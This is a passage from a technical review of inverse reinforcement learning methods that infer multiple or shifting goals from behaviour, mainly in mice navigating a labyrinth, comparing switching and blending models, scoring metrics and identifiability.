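The maps are not unique. Ashwood and colleagues point out that doubling a map and halving its weights leaves the reward unchanged. Mixing the maps can also leave it unchanged. In the corridor, we could replace "water" and "nest" with "water plus nest" and "water minus nest". Weights of 0.5 and 0.3 on the new maps give the same reward as 0.8 and 0.2 on the old ones. After suitable rescaling, the penalties are also the same, because every weight has the same $\sigma$. The fit therefore doesn't favour the pair that is easier to interpret.

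Another limitation is that the weights depend only on the time since the demonstration began, so all demonstrations share one set of curves. This is why the researchers first selected mouse trajectories with similar routes and timing. If animals change goals abruptly but at different moments, a shared curve can only describe the average, which may change smoothly. For example, if every animal starts out seeking water and has a 0.1 chance of giving up at each step, 59 percent are still seeking water after five steps and 35 percent after ten.

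### Adding up the values of modules

An older approach divides a task into modules, each with its own states and reward. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, use three modules for a person walking along a pavement: following the path, approaching targets and avoiding obstacles. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning adds up the rewards and then plans once. The modular method plans for each goal separately and then adds up the action values:

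$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, Q_n(s_n,a)$$

Here $s_n$ is the part of the situation that matters to module $n$, such as the distance and direction of an obstacle. $Q_n$ is the value of an action when the module's reward is 1. Multiplying a reward by some number multiplies its action values by the same number, so the method can compute each $Q_n$ in advance. The weights, which add up to 1, are then the only unknowns, and the method chooses them by maximum likelihood.

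This saves a lot of computation. The three modules have 121 states each, or 363 in total, whereas a single planning problem that combined them would have $121^3$, or about 1.8 million.

The disadvantage is that each module's values are computed as if it alone will control the later steps. Suppose the animal is in cell 5 of the corridor, there is a reward of 1 at each end, and the walk finishes when the animal reaches either one. If a reward $d$ steps away is worth $0.9^d$, the modular value of stepping right is $0.90 + 0.59 = 1.49$, and the value of stepping left is $0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46$. The sum counts both rewards although the animal can collect only one. Planning once with the combined reward gives 0.90 and 0.73, a much clearer preference for the water. Rothkopf and Ballard note that adding values is exact if each module learns them from what the walker does, but they fit their model with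 values computed for each task alone.

Their likelihood formula also appears to contain a mistake. It turns each module's values into probabilities separately and multiplies them, instead of applying the Boltzmann formula once to the summed values. Suppose the water and nest modules have equal weights, and each would give its preferred direction a probability of 0.9 at full weight. The formula then gives each direction a probability of $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.19$, so the two add up to 0.375 instead of 1. In simulations, the method still recovered the weights with a typical error below 0.15 for almost all combinations of true weights.

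*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the correct formula and applies the method to people. The researchers asked 25 students to walk through a virtual room containing a path, targets and obstacles. The instructions were to follow the path only, to follow it while avoiding obstacles, to follow it while collecting targets, or to do all three. Each module had its own reward and discount factor. The researchers estimated these from three of a person's walks under one instruction and used them to predict the fourth, which had a different layout.

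The table shows the average angle, in degrees, between the predicted and actual directions. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average.

| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, no modules | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Modules, reward sizes fixed | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Modules, reward sizes fitted | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

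Dividing the task into modules greatly improved the predictions. Fitting the size of each reward added little. The model in the middle row, which gives every relevant module a reward of 1 or −1, did about as well as the model with fitted rewards on two of the four tasks.

The fitted rewards carried over between tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the obstacle reward from the second task and the target reward from the third, and averaged the path rewards from both. After scaling, the average sizes were 0.415 for obstacles, 0.177 for targets and 0.408 for the path. Fitting the fourth task directly gave 0.422, 0.180 and 0.398. The match suggests that people valued obstacles and targets much the same whether they had two goals at once or three. These are averages over 25 people, though, so the match could be worse for individuals.

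The experiment does not show that people add up values. The researchers chose the modules by hand and did not test whether people instead attend to one module at a time, which would be a form of switching. They describe this as an open question.

### Wavering in the corridor

Suppose the animal in the corridor blends the two modules, with weight $w$ on water and $1-w$ on the nest. The probability of stepping right is then

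$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{9^{2w-1}}{1+9^{2w-1}}$$

The probability is 0.61 with $w = 0.6$ and 0.5 with equal weights. An animal that wants both things about equally therefore wavers between them, even though its reward never changes.

A switching model can mistake this for a series of changes of goal. If the goal has a 0.9 chance of staying the same at each step, the model treats one step in the opposite direction as a slip, as before. Two such steps in a row fit the other label 81 times better, which exactly offsets the penalty for switching there and back. With three in a row, the model switches labels. A hundred coin tosses contain about 12 runs of three or more on average, so the model would find many changes of goal even though there were none.

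More data would not solve the problem. If the fitted chance of switching rises to 0.5, each label no longer depends on the one before, and the probability of stepping right is 0.5, as it was for memoryless labels. The blend also predicts 0.5, so the two models give every possible recording the same probability, even though the animal always wants both things in the blend and changes its goal every two steps on average in the switching model.

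The models make different predictions when the animal can compromise. Suppose it is in an open field, with the nest to the north and water to the east. Walking directly towards a goal has value 1 for that goal's module, walking north-east has value 0.7 for both modules, and walking towards the other goal has value 0. With $\beta = 4$, an animal that blends the modules equally walks north-east 53 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for an animal that switches evenly between them. Environments with good compromises are therefore much more useful than corridors for telling the models apart.

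### Motifs as building blocks

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, propose a recent blended model. Its building blocks are "motifs", features of state–action pairs that the method learns from where actions lead. For a finite set of states, it looks for features $\phi_i$ that satisfy

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_i \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s')\,q(s')$$

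where $q$ is a probability distribution over states and $\mu_i$ describes which next states go with motif $i$. In the corridor, one motif could be "arrives in cell 3", which applies to a step right from cell 2 and a step left from cell 4.

If the reward is a weighted sum of motifs, so is the action value, because the expected future value depends on the state and action only through the same features:

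$$r(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(s,a)=\sum_i u_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

The method can therefore fit the weights $u_i$ directly to the recorded actions and then work out the reward weights $w_i$. The weights can differ between tasks or drift over time, under the same kind of random-walk prior as in dynamic inverse reinforcement learning.

On a 3 × 3 grid with nine tasks, one for each target cell, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. The method was given the task label for each demonstration. In the mouse maze, Wang and colleagues used an existing algorithm to divide the behaviour into seeking water, seeking home and exploring, then fitted one set of weights to each. Most motifs mattered mainly for one of the three. This analysis does not test whether goals drift, because the researchers had already divided the data into discrete modes.

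They did let the weights drift when they analysed the positions and velocities of eight body parts in freely moving mice. Their model predicted human descriptions of the behaviour better than three other methods, including a widely used hidden Markov model. They conclude that continuous combinations describe natural behaviour better than abrupt switches do. But they studied movements such as turning and grooming and did not infer rewards from them. A mouse's goals could change abruptly even while its movements changed smoothly.

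### Do goals change in steps?

Zhu and colleagues argue the opposite, that a step function describes changes in animals' intentions better than a smooth curve does. They base this partly on an earlier study, also led by Ashwood, which found that mice alternate between discrete strategies when making perceptual decisions. They also compared their switching method, HIQL, with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning.

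In their simulation, an agent started in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and headed for the opposite corner. Whenever it met a barrier, it had a 30 percent chance of switching between the "goal" policy and an "abandon" policy that led back to the start. If it was still going at the eighth step, it had a 50 percent chance of switching to the "abandon" policy. The full dataset had 1,024 demonstrations.

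HIQL predicted held-out actions better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning did. HIQL's expected value difference, where lower is better, was 5.58 for the "goal" policy and 6.39 for the "abandon" policy. At its best setting, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning had a lower difference for the "goal" policy, 2.97, but recovered the "abandon" policy poorly.

The simulated agent changed its goal in steps by design, so the experiment can't show that animals change theirs this way. In the simulation by Ashwood and colleagues, the weights instead drifted by design.

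It also doesn't show that HIQL did better because it models steps. HIQL also predicted better when each method had only one component and so couldn't represent a change of goal. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to HIQL's reward solver, which solves equations instead of searching for parameters. Another possible reason is that HIQL gives each state–action pair its own reward, 125 per component on this grid, while a goal map has only 25. The researchers also ran HIQL from ten random starting points and kept the result that predicted the test data best, which somewhat inflates its test scores.

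Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning was at a further disadvantage because all demonstrations share its weight curves. The agent met barriers at different times in different demonstrations, so its goals also changed at different times. Zhu and colleagues tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 10 and found that they made little difference with enough data. They take this as evidence that the method has trouble representing abrupt changes. But a larger $\sigma$ only lets a shared curve jump at the same time in every demonstration. Smoothness may still have caused some of the error, because the method underestimated how often the agent had given up after the eighth step, even though the possible change at that step came at a fixed time.

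The researchers draw the same conclusion from the mouse maze, but the methods compared there also differed in their solvers and kinds of reward. Sheng and colleagues repeat the objection that smooth change conflicts with evidence of discrete strategies, but they do not include dynamic inverse reinforcement learning in their own grid and maze comparisons.

A fair comparison would use the same solver, kind of reward and number of components for every model, with separate weight curves for each demonstration. It would need at least three models, because HIQL and dynamic inverse reinforcement learning differ both in whether rewards can mix and in whether they change gradually. One model would switch abruptly between single rewards, another would allow blends that change abruptly, and a third would allow blends that change gradually. Researchers could first simulate data from each model to check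 that the comparison identifies the right one. They could then fit all three to data from real animals and test how well each predicts the later steps of a demonstration from the earlier ones.

The result would still depend on how the animal plans. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that know in advance how their rewards will change. Even if we know such an agent's policy $\pi_t$ at every step, infinitely many reward sequences explain it:

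$$r_t(s,a) = \ln \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu_{t+1}(s')$$

The function $\nu_t$ can be anything, as long as it is zero after the last step. The researchers suggest two ways to choose among these rewards. One is to minimise the number of switches, which their algorithm does exactly by working backwards and making each stretch with a constant reward as long as possible. The other is to minimise the number of maps in a blend, which they can do efficiently only by approximation. Every reward sequence that satisfies the equation explains the policy perfectly, so goodness of fit gives no basis for choosing between few switches and few maps.

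Foresight can also make an abrupt change of reward look gradual. Suppose the animal in the corridor knows when the water will lose all its value and only the nest will matter. From cell 1 it needs six steps to reach the water, so it has no reason to set out when fewer than six steps remain. From cell 6 it needs only one step, so going is worthwhile until the last step. The animal's policy therefore changes one cell at a time as the deadline approaches, although its reward changes only once.

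## How well the methods recover the true structure

In a simulation, researchers choose the rewards and the labels, so they can check a method's answers against the true ones. A method may group the demonstrations perfectly but infer poor rewards for the groups, or it may split one goal into two components but infer both rewards correctly.

### Scoring the groups

The numbering of components is arbitrary. If the water is "component 1" in the simulation and "component 2" in a method's output, the method has not made an error. Clustering scores therefore depend only on which items are grouped together.

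The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of items. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a group in both the true and the inferred grouping, $T$ the number that share a true group, $I$ the number that share an inferred group, and $M$ the number of all pairs. Random groups of the same sizes would agree on about $TI/M$ pairs, so the index subtracts that amount:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - TI/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(T+I) - TI/M}$$

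Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. A common version is twice the mutual information divided by the sum of the two groupings' entropies. A grouping's entropy is the average of $-\ln p$ over all items, where $p$ is the share of the items in an item's group. Both scores are 1 for identical groupings. The table applies them to eight walks, four to the water and four to the nest.

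| Inferred groups | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| The two true groups | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nest walks split into two pairs | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| One nest walk placed with the water walks | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| All eight walks together | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Splitting one goal's walks into several groups lowers both scores, even if no group mixes walks from different goals. A middling score could therefore mean either that the method mixed walks from different goals or that it split one goal into too many groups.

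For methods that label each step, Ke and colleagues use a simpler measure. They find the most probable sequence of labels with the Viterbi algorithm and calculate the percentage of steps labeled correctly.

### Scoring the rewards

If $r$ is the true reward, $\pi$ the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that follows from the inferred reward, the expected value difference is

$$D = V_r^{\pi} - V_r^{\hat\pi}$$

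Suppose an animal starts in cell 4 of the corridor, three steps from the water, and earns 1 on reaching it. Walking there directly is worth $0.9^3 = 0.73$. An inferred reward that sends the animal straight to the water has a difference of zero, even if its numbers are very different from the true ones. One that sends the animal to the nest has a difference of 0.73. To average over the states, Zhu and colleagues use the mean squared error between the two sets of values and Sheng and colleagues use the mean absolute error, so their figures are not comparable.

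With several rewards, we also have to decide which inferred reward to compare with which true one. Snoswell and colleagues, who developed LiMIIRL, treat this as a minimum-cost flow problem. Each true reward $j$ sends out an amount equal to its share $\rho_j$ of the demonstrations, and each inferred reward $k$ takes in its own share $\hat\rho_k$. Sending one unit from $j$ to $k$ costs $D_{jk}$, the expected value difference between them:

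$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{j,k} F_{jk} D_{jk} \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_k F_{jk} = \rho_j, \quad \sum_j F_{jk} = \hat\rho_k$$

Suppose half the walks go to the water and half to the nest. A fit with only a water component must also account for the nest walks, which gives an error of $0.5 \times 0.73 = 0.36$. A fit with one water component and two identical nest components has zero error. We can therefore use this measure to check whether a set of rewards is accurate, but not whether the number of components is right.

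Mone and colleagues compare the rewards themselves, using the EPIC distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). EPIC removes certain differences that can't affect the best policy, then calculates the distance as $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, where $c$ is the correlation between the two rewards. Identical rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exact opposites 1.

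### Two simulated grids

Sheng and colleagues designed a world for PRISM in which an agent grows more likely to give up with each barrier it meets. It is the same size as the HIQL simulation and has the same "goal" and "abandon" policies. The researchers again generated 1,024 demonstrations and used each fifth in turn as test data.

PRISM predicted the held-out actions best, with HIQL close behind. The table shows the expected value differences. Each of the three single-reward methods produces only one policy, which the researchers compared with both true rewards. Inverse action-value iteration, used here on its own, is also the reward solver inside PRISM and HIQL.

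| Method | Components | Error on "goal" | Error on "abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Inverse action-value iteration | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 6.61 | 6.76 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error under both rewards, but their own figures show a lower error for the single-reward solver on "goal". This is probably because the agent spent most of its steps heading for the goal. A single reward fitted to all the steps then resembles the "goal" reward, and the solver uses all the data to estimate it instead of dividing the data between two rewards.

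PRISM made the best predictions but recovered the "abandon" reward rather badly. Its second component should help there, but its error is only 17 percent lower than that of the single-reward solver, which has no component for giving up. At the starting cell alone, the error is 35 percent lower. On "goal", PRISM's advantage over HIQL is 0.11, well within the variation between test sets.

Ke and colleagues ran a simulation that distinguishes recovering the labels from recovering the rewards. Their agent alternated between a home reward and a water reward given only for arriving at the water or leaving it. They recorded 200 demonstrations of 500 steps each and fitted four versions of SWIRL, which differed in whether the switching rule depended on the agent's location and whether the rewards depended on one position or the last two.

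Both versions with location-dependent switching found the segments reliably, so they identified fairly well when the agent changed its goal. Only the version that also used two positions recovered the rewards accurately.

The full version succeeded under ideal conditions, because the simulated agent followed the method's assumptions exactly. When Ke and colleagues scrambled some of the states and actions in the training data, accuracy stayed high below 10 percent scrambling, remained reasonable up to 30 percent and then fell. Random errors like these don't all shift the estimate in the same direction, so they are easier to tolerate than a wrong assumption, such as that the reward depends on only one position when it depends on two.

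### Right and wrong numbers of components

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. They trained one policy per aim and recorded 100 demonstrations from each. Two of the robots are arms. Reacher moves its fingertip to one of six targets, and Pusher moves a cylinder to one of six places. Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah each have three aims: to go forward, go backward or stay balanced.

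The main competing method was Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural-network method that must be given $K$ in advance, along with a few labelled demonstrations. The researchers simulated an underestimate of $K$ by withholding the labels for three of the six aims, and an overestimate by duplicating labelled demonstrations. The table gives the adjusted Rand index and includes k-means on the raw recordings as a simple comparison.

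| Robot | True $K$ | Ess-InfoGAIL, true $K$ | Ess-InfoGAIL, $K=12$ | k-means, true $K$ | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

A wrong $K$ made results much worse. On Hopper, Ess-InfoGAIL's groups went from perfect to nearly random when $K$ rose from 3 to 12. Its learned policies performed well on Hopper and Pusher with the correct $K$, but with a wrong one their performance declined on Hopper and collapsed on Pusher.

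When $K$ is too small, a method has to merge aims. With $K=3$ on Pusher, k-means scored 0.72 for NMI and 0.48 for ARI, the same scores one gets by merging the six aims into groups of three, two and one without splitting any aim.

The same kind of arithmetic explains CoMI-IRL's imperfect score on Reacher, where it found the twelve groups described earlier, one for each combination of target and elbow position. Splitting six equal groups exactly in half would give an NMI of 0.84 and an ARI of 0.62, and CoMI-IRL scored 0.84 and 0.63. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from splitting each target's group rather than from confusing one target with another.

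CoMI-IRL also did less well when the researchers held back some of the aims and added them later. It still found the six groups on Pusher, but it split the data into too many groups on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker.

Mone and colleagues also report silhouette scores, which don't require true labels. If $a$ is a demonstration's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. On Pusher, k-means and CoMI-IRL found the same groups, but their silhouettes were 0.15 and 0.98. The difference must come from the space in which each method's distances were measured. CoMI-IRL uses the output of a network trained to place similar demonstrations close together, so a high silhouette there mostly shows that the training worked, and would be weak evidence for the groups in data without known labels.

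Even grouping the demonstrations perfectly did not guarantee accurate rewards. The better of CoMI-IRL's two versions learned rewards with an average EPIC distance from the true rewards of 0.34 on Pusher, 0.37 on HalfCheetah and 0.56 on Hopper. With the correct $K$, Ess-InfoGAIL grouped every Hopper demonstration correctly and imitated the demonstrators well, but its rewards had a distance of 0.70, about the same as uncorrelated rewards would have.

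Part of the reason may be that the method trains a discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour and uses the result as a reward. Once the learner imitates well, the discriminator has few differences left to detect. Whatever the cause, good imitation is poor evidence that a method has found the demonstrator's reward.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Animal data have no true labels, so we can only compare the methods with one another and with what else we know about the animals. The mouse recordings mentioned throughout come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The maze's 127 positions form a branching tree with an entrance at one end and a water port at one of its tips. Within the first hour, the mice were taking the shortest route from the entrance to the water.

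Three of the switching methods give two different answers for the water-restricted mice.

| | HIQL | SWIRL | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 200, about 20 steps each | 238, 500 steps each | 238, 500 steps each |
| Preparation | Selected for similar routes | Raw record cut into pieces | Same as SWIRL |
| Components | "thirsty", "tired" | water, home, explore | water, home, explore |

Zhu and colleagues used the recordings that Ashwood and colleagues had selected. That selection probably removed much of the wandering, so a third component for exploration would have had little to explain.

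The amount of data matters too. Zhu and colleagues chose $K$ with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for its parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $L$ the likelihood, and a lower score is better. An extra component adds a reward for each of the $127 \times 4 = 508$ state–action pairs, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by at least $254 \ln n$. That is 0.53 per step with about 4,000 steps, as in the HIQL data, but only 0.025 per step with the 119,000 steps in the SWIRL data. These figures are rough because they depend on how one counts parameters and observations. But the gap is large enough that a third goal could improve predictions by the same amount per step in both datasets and pass the test only in the larger one. The two-component and three-component descriptions of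 the same mice may therefore be compatible.

HIQL's "thirsty" component takes the mouse along the shortest route to the water, and its "tired" component takes it back to the entrance and keeps it there. "Thirsty" is more probable at the start of a recording, and "tired" becomes more probable later. The fitted probability of switching from "thirsty" to "tired" is also higher than that of switching back. This pattern is plausible for a mouse that drinks and then goes home, but selecting recordings with similar routes may have made it look neater than it was.

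SWIRL received no information about where the water port and the entrance were. In the segments that its full version assigned to the water component, visits to the port came near the end, and many home segments ended at the entrance. Simpler versions switched rapidly between components and produced water segments with no visit to the port. These results are encouraging, but they aren't an independent check, because the visits are part of the movements the model fitted.

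The components' names also fit the reward maps only loosely. On a scale from 0 to 1, SWIRL's "explore" component assigns a reward of 0.7 to arriving at the water port from elsewhere, 1.0 to leaving it and 0.4 to staying there, so it also draws the mouse to the water. Ke and colleagues reasonably connect the reward for leaving with the 90-second wait between drinks, but one might have expected that reward in the water component.

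In PRISM's version, exploration has no main destination, and its preferred actions are less clear-cut than those of the other two components. A curious mouse might behave this way. We would also expect this pattern from a leftover category, because the model has to assign every step to some component, including steps that lead neither to the water nor home.

### Changing the thirst

A second group of ten mice explored the same labyrinth without being short of water. Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to 207 recordings of these mice, and the BIC again favoured two components. One was "tired", as before, but in place of "thirsty" there was "exploring", which kept the mouse moving about inside the labyrinth.

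When the experimenters changed the animals' need for water, the "thirsty" component, which seemed to represent that need, disappeared while the other one stayed. This is better evidence than a good fit, because the component should have appeared in both groups if it were a by-product of the fitting method or of the maze, for example because the maze's branches tend to funnel a wandering mouse towards the port.

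The comparison is limited because the two groups contained different mice and the researchers chose the names after looking at the maps. A model that described movements without rewards would also have differed between the groups, because mice that aren't thirsty have less reason to go to the port. The result therefore supports a link between the component and thirst, but it doesn't show that a reward function is the right way to describe it. Restricting water for the same mice on some days and not on others would avoid comparing different mice.

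The "exploring" component is also hard to interpret as an intention to explore. Its fitted chance of switching to "tired" is higher than its chance of continuing, so it lasts fewer than two steps on average each time it becomes active.

Ke and colleagues used a different kind of outside evidence, measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. They applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena, using nine common types of behaviour, such as sniffing and grooming, as the states. The model had five components. For two of them, the inferred rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with the average dopamine changes during the corresponding segments. SWIRL had not used the dopamine data, so these correlations do support the inferred rewards, though only moderately. But Ke and colleagues singled out these two components from the five, and dopamine changes do not directly measure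 how much a mouse values something.

### A score that keeps rising

When the true $K$ is unknown, researchers often increase the model's $K$ until the held-out log-likelihood stops improving. Ke and colleagues tried two to five components on the labyrinth and found that the log-likelihood levelled off only beyond four. The fourth component split exploration into two components with similar maps, so they presented three "for simplicity".

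Sheng and colleagues say they chose three because the task has two obvious events (drinking and going home), the score levels off from four, and SWIRL had used three. The second reason is doubtful. The table shows their scores, which appear to be averages per step, for the labyrinth and for recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control.

| $K$ | Labyrinth | Robot arm | Robot gain over $K=1$ | $\ln K$ |
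|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

On the labyrinth the gains shrink without stopping, and on the robot data there is no sign of a plateau. One possible reason is the problem with PRISM's input described earlier: the network sees the current action before it weights the policies that are supposed to predict that action. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the held-out score. The natural reading of their definitions is

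$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_t(k)\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $f_t(k)$ is the network's weight for component $k$. This measures prediction only if the weights don't depend on $a_t$.

If the network that chooses a component has already seen the movement being scored, extra components raise the score even when there are no hidden goals. For the robot data, the researchers sorted the arm's movements into 32 types. Suppose all 32 are equally likely at every step. A single component gives each type a probability of 1/32. Two components can cover 16 types each, and the network can choose the one that covers the movement, which raises the probability to 1/16. With $K$ components the probability is $K/32$, and the score is $\ln K$ higher than with one.

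The robot scores stay within 0.1 of $\ln K$ up to six components. Real phases of a task could produce a rise this large only if the earlier steps nearly always revealed the current phase and different phases shared hardly any movements. This is just about conceivable with four components, where Sheng and colleagues found segments with sharp boundaries, which they named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. With five or more, they report that the segments become too short to interpret and pick up brief adjustments of the gripper, yet the score keeps rising at nearly the same rate. Some of the names, such as grasp for the closing of the gripper, also describe types of movement more than goals.

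The phases may still be real, but the score can't be used to count them until someone recomputes it with weights that depend only on earlier actions. The network would also need retraining, because the current action influenced which steps each component learned from.

On the labyrinth, the gain at six components is 0.35, far below $\ln 6$, perhaps because of the smoothness penalties that the researchers used there. Their main comparison, in which PRISM scored −0.65 against −0.73 for SWIRL with two-position histories, is still affected. Ke and colleagues compute SWIRL's score with the forward pass, which never uses an action to choose the component that predicts it. If PRISM's score does use the action this way, the two scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that PRISM predicts the mice's behavior better.

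Setting $K$ to 3 does not guarantee three useful components. When Sheng and colleagues replaced PRISM's recurrent network with a transformer and kept $K=3$, the labyrinth score was −0.87, the same as with one component.

### Why extra components are hard to avoid

Even with a sound score, letting the data determine $K$ through a Dirichlet process mixture, as Choi and Kim do, has a known flaw. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) showed that when data come from a single bell curve, the model's probability for the correct answer, one component, goes to zero as the data grow. They later showed that the model also fails to converge on the true number for many other kinds of data, including nearly all discrete ones.

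The corridor example shows how this happens. Suppose $N$ walks all come from the water component. Under the Chinese restaurant process, a grouping that puts one particular walk in its own group has $\alpha/(N-1)$ times the prior probability of the correct grouping. This ratio is tiny for large $N$, but there are $N$ such groupings, one for each walk, so together they have about $\alpha$ times the prior probability of the correct one.

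The data don't remove them. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of walk $\tau$ under the water component and $m(\tau)$ its probability under a reward drawn afresh from the prior. Moving the walk into its own group multiplies the likelihood by $m(\tau)/p(\tau)$. This factor is usually below 1, but for odd-looking walks it is above 1, and its average over the walks that the water component produces is

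$$\sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\,\frac{m(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = \sum_{\tau} m(\tau) = 1$$

So the groupings with one stray walk remain, together, about $\alpha$ times as probable as the correct grouping, however many walks we record. With $\alpha = 1$, the correct grouping can never have much more than half the probability, and groupings with two or more strays reduce its share further.

The surplus groups in this example are very small. If a researcher discarded every group with fewer than, say, five walks, the number of groups left might well be right, but the cut-off would then be another setting that determines $K$.

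Hidden Markov models have a different weakness when the number of states must be chosen from the data. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated data that violated the models' assumptions in various realistic ways. Standard criteria, including the BIC, tended to choose more hidden states than the simulation contained, because an extra state can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model.

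Suppose an animal always wants the water, but steps towards it with probability 0.95 when fresh and 0.70 when tired, and spends long periods in each condition. A single component can only fit the average, 0.825, which gives a log-likelihood of −0.464 per step. Two components can reach about −0.405. Over 10,000 steps the second component improves the log-likelihood by about 590, while the BIC penalty for its 14 extra rewards is only about 64 on the same scale. The BIC will therefore select two components that have the same destination and differ only in how steadily the animal walks there. More data makes this worse, because the improvement grows in proportion to the number of steps and the penalty grows only with its logarithm.

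All the models fitted to the labyrinth data simplify the mice in some such way. For instance, none of them represents the 90-second timer. Some of the additional components may be compensating for these simplifications, which would explain why the scores rise gradually and why SWIRL's two exploration maps are similar.

Pohle and colleagues advise researchers to use the criteria as a guide, look closely at the competing models, and choose with the animal's biology and the study's purpose in mind. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that setting $K$ by hand lets researchers choose how finely to distinguish intentions. For the mice that picked between two water spouts, the BIC supported two and three components about equally, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because the result was easier to interpret biologically. The third component separated mice that deliberately tried the other spout from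 mice that had stopped paying attention.

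## What observed behaviour cannot settle

Even with unlimited recordings of the same animal and a known number of components, we could still be unsure of each component's policy and the reward behind it. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. The component policies are usually identifiable, except that their labels are arbitrary, but the rewards usually are not.

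### Recovering the policies

The components can be numbered in any order, so any answer has $K!$ equivalent versions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, consider this "label swapping" harmless for maximum likelihood but warn that it can cause problems for Bayesian methods. For example, if the numbering changes partway through a sampling run, an average of "component 1" over the run mixes the rewards for water and the nest.

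Whether we can recover the policies depends on how many steps share a label. Suppose the water and nest components each produce half of the animal's walks. If each recording contains one step, half of the steps go right, as they would if a fair coin chose the direction. If each contains two steps, both go right in 41 percent of walks and both go left in another 41 percent. These figures rule out a fair coin, but a different pair of components also produces them. One component goes right with probability 0.82 at each step and produces 61 percent of the walks, and the other always goes left. A third step distinguishes the two pairs, because the probability that all three steps go right is 0.365 under the true pair and 0.336 under the other.

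Allman and colleagues obtain a general condition from a theorem by Kruskal. It concerns three observations that are independent once we know the label. For each observation $j$, we make a table with one row per component, listing the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Let $I_j$ be the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. The shares and probabilities are then identifiable, up to renaming, if

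$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2K + 2$$

In the corridor, each table has the rows $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, so each $I_j$ is 2 and the total of 6 just meets the condition. If there are more than three observations, we can combine them into three blocks. When each observation has two possible outcomes and its own probabilities, $2\lceil\log_2 K\rceil+1$ observations are enough for almost every model, so five are enough for three or four components. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in parameter space. A model in which two components have identical policies is an exception, because we could move any amount of share from one to the other.

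In a real walk, the place where an animal takes its second step depends on its first, so the steps are not independent even when we know the label. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) study such data in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*. They prove that $K^2|S|$ trajectories of length $K^{3/2}t_{\text{mix}}$ are enough to recover every label, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the mixture. Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the time a trajectory takes to forget where it began. On a simulated grid with two components, their method labelled 96.6 percent of trajectories correctly, compared with 73.2 percent for EM from a random start.

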